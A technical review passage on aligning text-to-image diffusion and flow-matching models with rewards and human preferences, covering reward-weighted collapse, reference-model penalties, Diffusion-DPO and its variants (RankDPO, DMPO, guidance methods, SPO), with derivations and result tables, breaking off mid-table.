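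Stopping after a few rounds helps. With weights of 1.2 and 1.0, the weaker kind takes 26 rounds to fall below 1%, and with weights of 1.01 and 1.00 it takes 462. But it is hard to say how many rounds a training run amounts to. Fan and colleagues' algorithm draws new samples from the current model for every parameter update, and one such update falls far short of a perfectly learned round.

Limited capacity protects the model less than one might expect. A small network, or a LoRA correction, may be unable to learn a complicated reweighting of all possible images, which slows the process. But the end point is easy to represent. If every output is the same image $x^*$, the correct velocity is

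$$v(x_t, t) = \frac{x_t - x^*}{t}$$

and a network needs to store just one picture to compute it. Total collapse is among the simplest things a flow-matching model can learn.

### A penalty on the distance to the reference model

To counter this collapse, Fan and colleagues propose penalising the distance between the tuned model and a frozen reference model. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$, because the KL divergence takes too much computation here. The square of this distance is the average squared distance between paired outputs of the two models, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible. Nobody can find the best pairing for real image models, but the average for any pairing is an upper bound on $W_2^2$.

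A convenient one is to start both models from the same noise and pair the two results. At any moment the gap between the two paths grows for two reasons. The models may assign different velocities to the same point, and the paths may already be at different points, where the reference model's own velocity differs. If that velocity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, existing gaps grow by a factor of at most $e^{L}$ over the whole path. Squaring and averaging gives Theorem 3:

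$$W_2^2(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; e^{2L} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\, dt$$

The right-hand side contains only velocities, which both networks output anyway. The new loss drops the constant and adds the rest with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_w(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

The penalty requires one extra forward pass through the reference model for each training example. The bound can be very loose. With $L = 5$, the constant $e^{2L}$ is about 22,000, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee that the two models produce similar images. The penalty is better thought of as a force that pulls the velocities back toward the reference model's.

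The strength of that pull follows from the loss. At a given noisy image, a squared-error loss is lowest at a weighted average of its targets, so the best velocity is

$$v = \frac{\bar w\, v_w + \lambda\, v_{\text{ref}}}{\bar w + \lambda}$$

where $v_w$ is the velocity that reward weighting alone would give and $\bar w$ is the average weight of the clean images that could lie behind this noisy one. In each round the model goes a fraction $\lambda/(\bar w + \lambda)$ of the way back to the reference. This makes the result sensitive to the scale of the reward in a way that plain weighting is not. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which leaves Theorem 1 unchanged but weakens the penalty. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, Fan and colleagues set $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ and used raw CLIP scores, which start at about 29. The weights are then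 around 18, and the pull is about 5% per perfect round.

Fan and colleagues also derive the long-run distribution under the penalty (Theorems 4 and 5). In their formula, an image's probability rises with its accumulated reward and falls with the accumulated gap between the two models around that image. This result is less solid than the collapse theorems because its proof assumes that a trained model gives each image a probability that falls exponentially with the training loss on that image, which training with squared error doesn't guarantee.

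### Reward against variety in the experiments

The smallest experiment tunes a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even numbers. The reward is a classifier's probability of "even" minus its probability of "odd", so a perfect model scores 1. Without the penalty, the model quickly came close to that score, and a steeper weight (a larger $\tau$) left less variety among the digits. With $\tau = 10$, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.8 restored variety and lowered the reward only slightly. Lemma 1 alone would predict a slow loss of variety among clear even digits, since they should all score nearly the same. But a difference of 0.01 in the classifier's probability of "even" changes the reward by 0.02, which at $\tau = 10$ changes the weight by about 22% in every round, and small batches add random losses.

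A second experiment rewards a CIFAR-10 image model for producing pictures that compress to small JPEG files. This reward has an obvious degenerate optimum, a flat patch of colour, because few images compress to smaller files. Fan and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 0 to 1 and plotted the final reward against the distance from the reference model. Both fell steadily as the weight rose, so a developer can choose a trade-off between them. The fall in distance was expected, because they measured it by the same upper bound that the penalty minimises. The fall in reward is the more useful finding, because it shows how much reward is lost by staying closer to the reference model. They advise starting with a small penalty and a fairly large $\tau$, then trying several penalty weights.

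The first text-image alignment experiment tuned the CIFAR-10 model towards captions such as "an image of cat". The penalised versions produced more varied cats at a similar final reward. The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 3, with LoRA and CLIP similarity as the reward, to compare the paper's method with RAFT and with ReFT, another method that can train on a model's own outputs. Without the penalty, each method produced nearly identical pictures for the prompt "a cat in the sky". The averages below are over 64 samples, and diversity is the mean distance between the CLIP embeddings of pairs of images.

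| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | 28.69 | 4.78 | – | – |
| Reward-weighted | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

RAFT lost more than half of the model's diversity and gained only 0.6 points of CLIP score. Fan and colleagues present this as confirming Lemma 1, which predicts collapse onto the best image. But RAFT's average score of 29.30 is well below what the same generator reached under reward weighting, so the result looks more like the collapse that small samples cause, in which the model converges early on whichever images happened to be selected.

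The penalty also raised the CLIP score of all three methods, although in theory it should lower the reward, as it did in the compression experiment. One explanation, which fits the result of Ferbach and colleagues, is that the penalty keeps the model's outputs varied for longer. Selection can only improve a model whose outputs differ in score, so a model that loses its variety early also stops improving. This is a guess, and it can't be confirmed or ruled out with 64 samples from a comparison run by the developers of one of the methods. Even so, a developer who sees RAFT stall on a flow-matching model has reason to try the penalty before increasing $K$.

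### Mixing in real data

Another way to keep the model from drifting is to train each round partly on reference data. Ferbach and colleagues came to this idea by studying models that learn from their own outputs, which they call self-consuming. Midjourney users usually get four images for a prompt and enlarge their favourite, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged ones. Training the next model on such data is a form of reward-ranked fine-tuning, even if unintended.

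Let $s$ be the share of reference data in each round. It can consist of real images or of saved outputs from the untuned model, so the method doesn't require a new dataset. Suppose that at some point no image is more than $M$ times as likely as in the reference distribution. Selection multiplies this by at most $K$, and mixing brings it down to at most $s + (1-s)KM$. The limit $M$ survives the round if it equals

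$$M = \frac{s}{1 - (1-s)K}$$

which is a positive number only if $s > 1 - 1/K$. Above that threshold, the model can never drift further than this, however many rounds it goes through. The proof needs only the factor $K$, so it covers RAFT's hard selection too. But the threshold is demanding. With four candidates, more than 75% of the data must come from the reference, and with 20 candidates more than 95%. The guarantee is also restrictive, since at $K = 4$ and $s = 0.9$ no image can ever become more than 1.5 times as likely as it was.

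Under hard selection, collapse occurs when the share of reference data, $s$, falls below a sharp threshold. Mixing in reference data changes the recursion for the reward distribution to $F_{n+1} = sF + (1-s)F_n^K$. Just below the highest reward, where $F$ is practically 1, the limit of $F_n$ is the smallest solution of $g = s + (1-s)g^K$. If $s is below the threshold, $g$ is less than 1, and the remaining probability, $1 - g$, is concentrated on the highest-reward image. With half reference data and best-of-4 selection, $g$ is 0.54, so 46% of all outputs would eventually be the same image.

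Experiments by Ferbach and colleagues suggest that soft selection has milder effects. They retrained a flow-matching model of CIFAR-10 in rounds, generating 50,000 images each time and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the model produced almost nothing but airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. In both runs, the distance between the generated and real collections, measured by FID, rose sharply. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, still improved.

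With two-thirds real data in each round, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The experiment kept one image in twenty, which suggests $K = 20$. The guarantee would then require over 95% real data, so the model remained stable well outside the range that the theory covers. The experiments ran for a limited number of rounds and retraining is slow (20 rounds took about 22 hours on one A100 graphics card), so it is uncertain how long this stability would last.

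Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to raters who have different tastes and make random errors. They prove that above the same threshold of $1 - 1/K$, training converges to one distribution from any starting point, and a small change in the rewards changes this distribution only a little. Without reference data, the process still converges, but a small change in the rewards can lead to a completely different result. When a learned scorer makes the choice, its smallest errors can therefore decide what the model ends up producing. In the cat example, with weights of 1.001 and 1.000, the left-facing cats eventually take over, but if an error of 0.002 reverses the order, the right-facing ones do.

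Reference data offers less protection when an attacker manipulates the selection. In CIFAR-10 experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), mixing in real images moved the generated classes back towards their true proportions, but a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against the attack.

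## Diffusion-DPO on text-to-image models

Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 as the first adaptation of DPO to diffusion models. Unlike RAFT, it trains on both the winner and the loser of each preference pair, and it doesn't run the sampler or a reward model during training. DPO's formula contains the probability of a finished image, which Diffusion-DPO's derivation has to avoid computing.

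### From whole paths to single steps

For a model with computable probabilities, DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the recorded verdicts, with the model's own implicit reward in place of $r$. The probability of one complete denoising path $x_{0:T} = (x_T, \dots, x_0)$, unlike that of a finished image, is a simple product of Gaussian steps. Lai and colleagues therefore work with paths. They give each path a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ and maximise

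$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T} \sim p_\theta}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\big)$$

This penalty is at least as strict as the one on finished images, because it also counts differences between the denoising paths of two models that produce the same images.

As with finished images, solving the optimum for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(c)$, now with the probabilities of whole paths. The preference data contains only finished images, so the reward of an image is the average of $R$ over the paths that end in it. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(c)$ and leaves

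$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{paths to } x^w,\, x^l}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

This version can't be used for training either. The sampler starts from noise, and there is no efficient way to make it end at a chosen image. The inner average also depends on the parameters being trained, which makes its gradient noisy, and each path has hundreds or thousands of steps to evaluate under two models.

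Jensen's inequality removes the long sum. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its $T$ steps, or $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. The function $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}$ is convex, so its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. Moving the averages over $t$ and $x_t$ outside the function therefore gives an upper bound:

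$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta T\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}\right]\right)$$

Training can now draw one noise level per pair. It still needs noisy images from the model's own paths to $x^w$ and $x^l$, and here the derivation substitutes the forward process $q$, which simply mixes the finished image with noise. Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the forward process has a known Gaussian distribution for $x_{t-1}$, and the average log-ratio under it is a difference of two divergences:

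$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Between Gaussians of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. The means differ only through the true and the predicted noise, so each divergence is a constant times a denoising loss. Write $\ell_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2$ for the denoising loss on one noisy copy of $x$, and fold $T$ and the constants into $\beta$. The result is the Diffusion-DPO loss:

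$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\beta\, m), \qquad m = \big[\ell_\theta(x^w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^w)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(x^l) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is negative when tuning has improved the denoising of the winner more than that of the loser.

The switch to the forward process is an approximation and, unlike Jensen's inequality, gives no bound. It would be exact if the model's denoising steps perfectly reversed the noising process, and a good reference model comes close to that on images like its training data. For the losing images, the approximation probably gets worse during training, because the loss falls when the model denoises them badly.

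### The loss on one pair

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, used $\beta = 2000$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose the reference model has a denoising loss of 0.1000 on both images of a pair, and the tuned model has 0.0995 on the winner and 0.1005 on the loser. The margin is −0.001. Multiplying by $-\beta$ gives 2, so the sigmoid is 0.88 and the DPO loss is 0.13. If the tuned model's two values are swapped, the margin is +0.001, the sigmoid is 0.12 and the DPO loss is 2.13. The last column below is one minus the sigmoid, which scales the pair's gradient.

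| Margin | Sigmoid | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +0.001 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins in the middle row. A one percent change in a denoising loss is enough to move a pair far from it. The DPO loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to minus infinity, so every pair keeps contributing a gradient, although the gradient shrinks as the margin falls. A margin of −0.001 can also come from a rise of 0.0005 in the winner's loss and 0.0015 in the loser's, so the margin doesn't show whether the winner's own loss has fallen.

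The bound from Jensen's inequality can be loose. For example, a pair might have a margin of −0.003 at one noise level and +0.001 at another, where a negative margin means the model favours the winner. The loss at the average margin, −0.001, would be 0.13, but Diffusion-DPO averages the losses at the two levels, 0.002 and 2.13, and gets 1.06. It therefore keeps training hard on the second level even though the model already favours the winner overall. This assumes that the preference between the finished images holds at every noise level.

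To interpret a published $\beta$, readers need to know whether the code sums or averages the squared error. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers, so summing instead of averaging has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 16,384. The example above assumes averaging.

Each pair needs four forward passes, because both models have to denoise both images. Only the tuned model needs backpropagation. The pseudo-code by Li and colleagues uses the same noise level and noise pattern for the winner and loser. This probably makes the signal less erratic, since an unusually difficult noise pattern then affects both images.

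### Pick-a-Pic

The pairs usually come from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset collected on a website where people typed prompts, compared two generated images and marked a favourite or a tie. Li and colleagues removed the ties, which made up about 12% of the second version, leaving 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt. The images came from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The guidance weight also varied, so some choices may reflect differences in sampler settings.

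Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* that the dataset's images are 512 pixels wide, while most newer generators work at 1,024, and that the models that generated them are out of date. They also consider the prompts too few and too uniform. Collecting new comparisons for each generation of models would be expensive. They estimate that the dataset's 959,000 comparisons would cost $47,950 to buy at a standard rate of five cents each, although the website got them from its own users.

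The quality of the preference data may not match the model being trained. Many of the images are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so even the rejected ones may have qualities it should learn. For a recent generator, even the preferred images may be worse than its own output. Offline DPO can't correct for either mismatch.

### Pairs labelled by reward models

Karthik and colleagues replaced the human judges with reward models. They took Pick-a-Pic's prompts, generated one image per prompt with each of four models (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade), and scored the images with five reward models. For each image they computed $\phi$, the share of comparisons it won. Each image is compared with three others under five reward models, so one that wins 12 of its 15 comparisons has $\phi = 0.8$. The dataset, Syn-Pic, has 232,000 images and cost about $200,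 nearly all of it spent on generating the images.

Four ranked images contain six pairs, and their loss, RankDPO, sums the Diffusion-DPO loss over all six with weights. With $s_i = \ell_\theta(x_i) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$ and $\tau_i$ for the rank of image $i$,

$$L_{\text{Rank}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\beta(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

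$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\phi_i} - 2^{\phi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

The weight is large when the scores are far apart and one of the images is near the top. If the four images have $\phi$ of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the pair made up of the first and last images counts about 13 times as much as the pair made up of the second and third. The weighting restores some information about how clear the win was, which a binary preference label discards.

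The experiments tuned SDXL and tested it on DPG-Bench, a set of prompts that average 67 words. A question-answering model answers questions about the image, and the prompt score is the percentage of answers that match what the prompt requires. Another model rates visual quality from 0 to 1.

| Tuning of SDXL | Prompt score | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
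| DPO, Pick-a-Pic | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Syn-Pic winners | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic, one reward model | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic, five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, Syn-Pic | 79.26 | 0.81 |

Better data improves the prompt score more than the ranking weights do. Switching from Pick-a-Pic to Syn-Pic with the same loss adds 2.1 points, and the ranking weights add another 0.4. Training against the rejected images adds 2.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone, which is direct evidence that rejected images contain useful information.

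The random-label result is a reason for some caution about small differences. If every label is random, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where the untuned model already is, so DPO should have nothing to learn. Yet the prompt score rose by one point, about half the gain from Pick-a-Pic. The rise could be evaluation noise or a side effect of training on these images, and either could also explain part of the other gains in the table.

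Some of the improvement in visual quality comes from imitating other generators. When Karthik and colleagues built a similar dataset from SDXL's images alone, RankDPO's prompt score fell only slightly, to 78.40, but its visual quality score fell to 0.74. In a user study on 450 prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images in 56% to 60% of comparisons with untuned SDXL and with SDXL tuned with DPO on Pick-a-Pic. RankDPO also raised the prompt score of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 85.54 to 86.78, although the model's developers had already tuned it with DPO on three million human preferences.

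Synthetic labels reintroduce the reward model that DPO had made unnecessary, along with the scorers' biases. The risk is smaller than in RAFT or DDPO because the scorers rate a fixed set of images from other models. The tuned model can still learn a bias that all five scorers share, but it can't search during training for new images that they score too highly. One of the five, VQAScore, is also a test metric in the paper, so gains on it are less informative than gains on the independent prompt score above.

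### How Diffusion-DPO scores as a baseline

Two later papers tested the models that Diffusion-DPO's developers trained on Pick-a-Pic and released. Li and colleagues tested the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) tested that version and the SDXL version. The table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts on which the tuned model's image outscores the untuned model's. PickScore is a reward model also trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 is a reward model trained on another collection of human choices.

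| Model and test | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, SD 1.5 (2025 test) | 73.2 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO, SD 1.5 (2026 test) | 76.4 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 |
| Winners only, SD 1.5 (2025 test) | 74.6 | 82.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO, SDXL (2026 test) | 71.7 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 65.8 |

Diffusion-DPO improves on the untuned model by every measure. The gain is largest for SD 1.5 on PickScore, as expected, since PickScore was trained on the same data. The first two rows are apparently for the same released model but differ by up to five points, so a gap of that size between methods in different papers means little.

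More surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning on only the winners (third row) beats Diffusion-DPO in all five columns. Li and colleagues also report average scores on three sets of prompts, and fine-tuning on the winners scores higher in all 15 comparisons. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score rises from −0.15 to 0.08 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.50 with fine-tuning on the winners.

The opposite happened with SDXL on Syn-Pic, where DPO clearly beat winners-only training. A likely reason for the difference is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weaker than the generators behind Pick-a-Pic, so it learns a lot from imitating their better images, while DPO pushes it away from losers that are often better than its own output. SDXL has less to gain from imitation. The two experiments also used different datasets and metrics, so this explanation remains untested. Still, for an older or weaker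 model, plain fine-tuning on the winners is worth trying before DPO.

### Does the loss average over tastes?

Li and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's modest scores to the direction of its KL divergence. Let $p^*$ be the ideal tuned model. The forward divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)$ averages over samples from $p^*$, so it is large when the trained model gives little probability to images people like. The reverse divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$ averages over the trained model's own samples, so it is large when the model makes images people don't like.

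The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the model's distribution matches $p^*$, so the choice between them matters only if the network can't represent $p^*$. Suppose the ideal distribution has two narrow peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can produce only a single bell curve. Minimising the forward divergence centres the curve at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2. The model's most likely output is then 0, where the ideal density is 2% of its peak value. Minimising the reverse divergence fits the curve closely around one peak and leaves out the other. If the peaks are photographic and painterly pictures, the model trained with the forward divergence makes blends of the two that people don't like.

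Their Theorem 1 states that the gradient of Diffusion-DPO equals the gradient of a forward divergence on paths. They then propose Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO), which reverses the direction. With $u = -\beta m$, its loss for a pair is

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(u)\,\log\frac{\operatorname{sigmoid}(u)}{1-\alpha} + \operatorname{sigmoid}(-u)\,\log\frac{\operatorname{sigmoid}(-u)}{\alpha}$$

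This is the reverse divergence between the model's predicted preference and a label that gives the winner a probability of $1 - \alpha$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$. Differentiating both losses with respect to $u$ shows how they differ on a pair at $\beta = 2000$.

| Margin | Pull under Diffusion-DPO | Pull under DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0023 | 0.01 | 0 |
| −0.001 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
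| +0.001 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| +0.003 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

DMPO stops widening a margin once the predicted probability reaches 99%. It also gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, whereas Diffusion-DPO gives these pairs the most weight. Such pairs include labelling mistakes and the preferences of people with unusual tastes. In effect, when people disagree, DMPO ignores the preferences that conflict with the model's existing ranking.

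On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO's images beat Diffusion-DPO's on 73.4% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts by PickScore and 68.4% by ImageReward. The advantage over winners-only fine-tuning is much narrower, with win rates of 67.2% by PickScore but between 50.2% and 53.2% by the other four scorers. The abstract's claim that DMPO outperforms all baselines "by at least 64.6% in PickScore" refers to win rates like these. The average PickScore rises by about 3%, from 0.2106 under Diffusion-DPO to 0.2165. People also preferred DMPO to every baseline in a user study with 100 prompts.

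These results support DMPO as a loss but give little evidence on whether averaging over tastes was the problem. The theorem assumes unlimited images per prompt, all drawn from the reference model, whereas Pick-a-Pic provides pairs from other generators. DMPO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in its stopping point, its treatment of misranked pairs and the strength of its early updates, and any of these could explain the gain. The comparison also favours DMPO, because Li and colleagues chose its best-performing checkpoint and compared it with a Diffusion-DPO model that others had released.

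Both losses also target the same ideal model, which assumes a single reward for everyone, so people's different tastes are pooled whichever divergence is used. The tables don't measure the diversity of DMPO's output, though a loss designed to concentrate on the main peak would be expected to reduce it.

DMPO's derivation also has a gap. Its loss is not convex everywhere, so Jensen's inequality doesn't always apply. Li and colleagues argue that training starts at $u = 0$ and moves upwards through a region where the loss is convex. At $\alpha = 0.01$, that region extends down only to about $u = -0.4$, which at $\beta = 2000$ is a margin of +0.0002. Individual pairs at individual noise levels can easily fall below that value of $u$ even if the average rises.

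### Preference as a guidance signal

Jiang and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that Diffusion-DPO overfits and can collapse onto a few outputs. In their toy experiment, a small diffusion model generates points from eight clusters, and random preference pairs favour four of them. The DPO-tuned model deviates from the ideal distribution, and with long training it loses some clusters it should keep. Both diagnoses can be right, because the forward-KL argument assumes unlimited data. On a fixed set of pairs, each labelled once, training can always lower the Diffusion-DPO loss further by widening the margin on every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

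Their remedy, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), applies the formula of classifier-free guidance to the tuned and the reference model at every sampling step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary DPO-tuned model. Larger weights amplify the changes made by tuning, so a short, conservative training run can be enough. If the tuned model had reached DPO's optimum for some $\beta$, a weight of $w$ would approximate the optimum for $\beta/w$. Users can choose after training how far to move from the reference model, which $\beta$ otherwise fixes in advance.

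The second version, contrastive PGD or cPGD, drops the DPO loss altogether. It trains one copy of the model on the winners and another on the losers, both with the plain denoising loss, and combines them during sampling:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

The rejected images still influence the result, but no network is trained to denoise badly. This avoids the unbounded term in the Diffusion-DPO loss and also removes the extra weight DPO puts on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

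Jiang and colleagues trained both versions on Pick-a-Pic at about a twentieth of the original Diffusion-DPO learning rate. They trained PGD for 2,000 steps and each half of cPGD for 500. The table shows win rates against the untuned model, averaged over six scorers and two sets of prompts. In the last two rows, a DPO-tuned model replaces $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ as the starting point for guidance.

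| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| cPGD | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| PGD added to a DPO-tuned model | 66.1 | 74.8 |
| cPGD added to a DPO-tuned model | 71.6 | 71.2 |

Guidance gains five points on SDXL, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 plain PGD is no better than Diffusion-DPO, and only the contrastive version, cPGD, helps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cPGD works better when the training images are much better than the model's own. Their explanation fits the strong results of winners-only fine-tuning on the same model, since that is half of cPGD.

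The last two rows make the overfitting diagnosis less certain. Adding guidance to the DPO-tuned SDXL raises its win rate from 65.2 to 74.8, so the released model still had room to move in the preferred direction. It may be weak on these prompts because it hadn't moved far enough. A fairer test would tune Diffusion-DPO's $\beta$ and training length as carefully as the guidance weight.

The ordering was similar on HPDv3, a newer dataset with 1.17 million annotated pairs. The average score from HPSv3, a reward model, was 7.08 for untuned SDXL, 8.26 with DPO, 9.24 with cPGD and 10.07 with PGD. On a smaller subset of high-quality images, cPGD did best on all six scorers.

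In the SDXL tests, scores improved as the guidance weight rose to about 6 and then fell. High weights made images look unnatural and eventually chaotic, though modules with less training degraded less. PGD also doubles image generation time because each step runs two networks, and the formula for cPGD contains three. Jiang and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce cPGD's combined predictions, which removes the extra generation time but requires another round of training. This network still scored higher than the alternatives they compared it with.

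## One verdict applied to every denoising step

Diffusion-DPO gets one verdict per pair of finished images and applies it at every noise level and to every part of both images. Liu and colleagues call this a key limitation. The early steps settle an image's layout and the late ones produce its detail, and either can be good while the other is bad.

Suppose the prompt is "a horse in a meadow". Image A squeezes the horse into a corner but draws it well. Image B places the horse nicely but gives it five legs. Most people would pick A. At high noise levels, where only the rough arrangement is visible, B is the better image, yet Diffusion-DPO trains the model towards A's cramped layout. The preferred image can also have the better layout but worse details. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues)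 shows such a pair for "A cat jumps on a dog", in which the cat's leg merges with the dog's body in the preferred image, so the late steps learn from the merged leg.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, put the problem more formally. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so one noisy image can lead to many finished ones. Its quality is the average reward of all of them:

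$$Q(x_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x_0) \mid c, x_{t-1}\big]$$

The verdict on a pair is based on only one finished image from each side. If images finished from noisy image A score 0.5 higher on average than those from B, and the remaining steps add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward, B's finished image still scores higher 36% of the time.

These errors mostly make training less efficient, because the better noisy image is still labelled the winner more often than not and the mistakes average out over many pairs. They do lasting harm when two qualities trade off against each other throughout the dataset, as motion and cleanness do in video.

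### SPO: a preference model for noisy images

Liang and colleagues' method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO, at first called step-aware), replaces the single verdict with a new one at each step. From a noisy image $x_t$, the current model draws four candidates for $x_{t-1}$. A step-aware preference model scores them, and the best and worst become the winner and loser. The loss is DPO on that single step:

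$$L_t(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}\right)$$

SPO draws the candidates it compares from the model's own sampler, so it can compute their step probabilities exactly, without Diffusion-DPO's forward-process approximation. The sampler then continues from one of the four candidates, chosen at random.

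SPO also needs a preference model. Liang and colleagues started from PickScore, made it depend on the noise level, and trained it on the 580,000 labelled pairs in the first version of Pick-a-Pic. They added the same noise to both images in a pair and kept the human verdict on the clean ones. This assumes that the verdict still holds for the noisy images, which is the assumption SPO is meant to remove. It does less harm here because a model trained on so many pairs learns how often a given noisy image belongs to the winner, which averages out the quirks of individual pairs. The candidates it later compares also share a layout, so its scores mostly reflect detail. Fine-tuning the diffusion model needs only prompts, and Liang and colleagues used 4,000.

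On SDXL, SPO beat the released Diffusion-DPO model on all four automatic scores. The last column is GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetics | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 53.4 |
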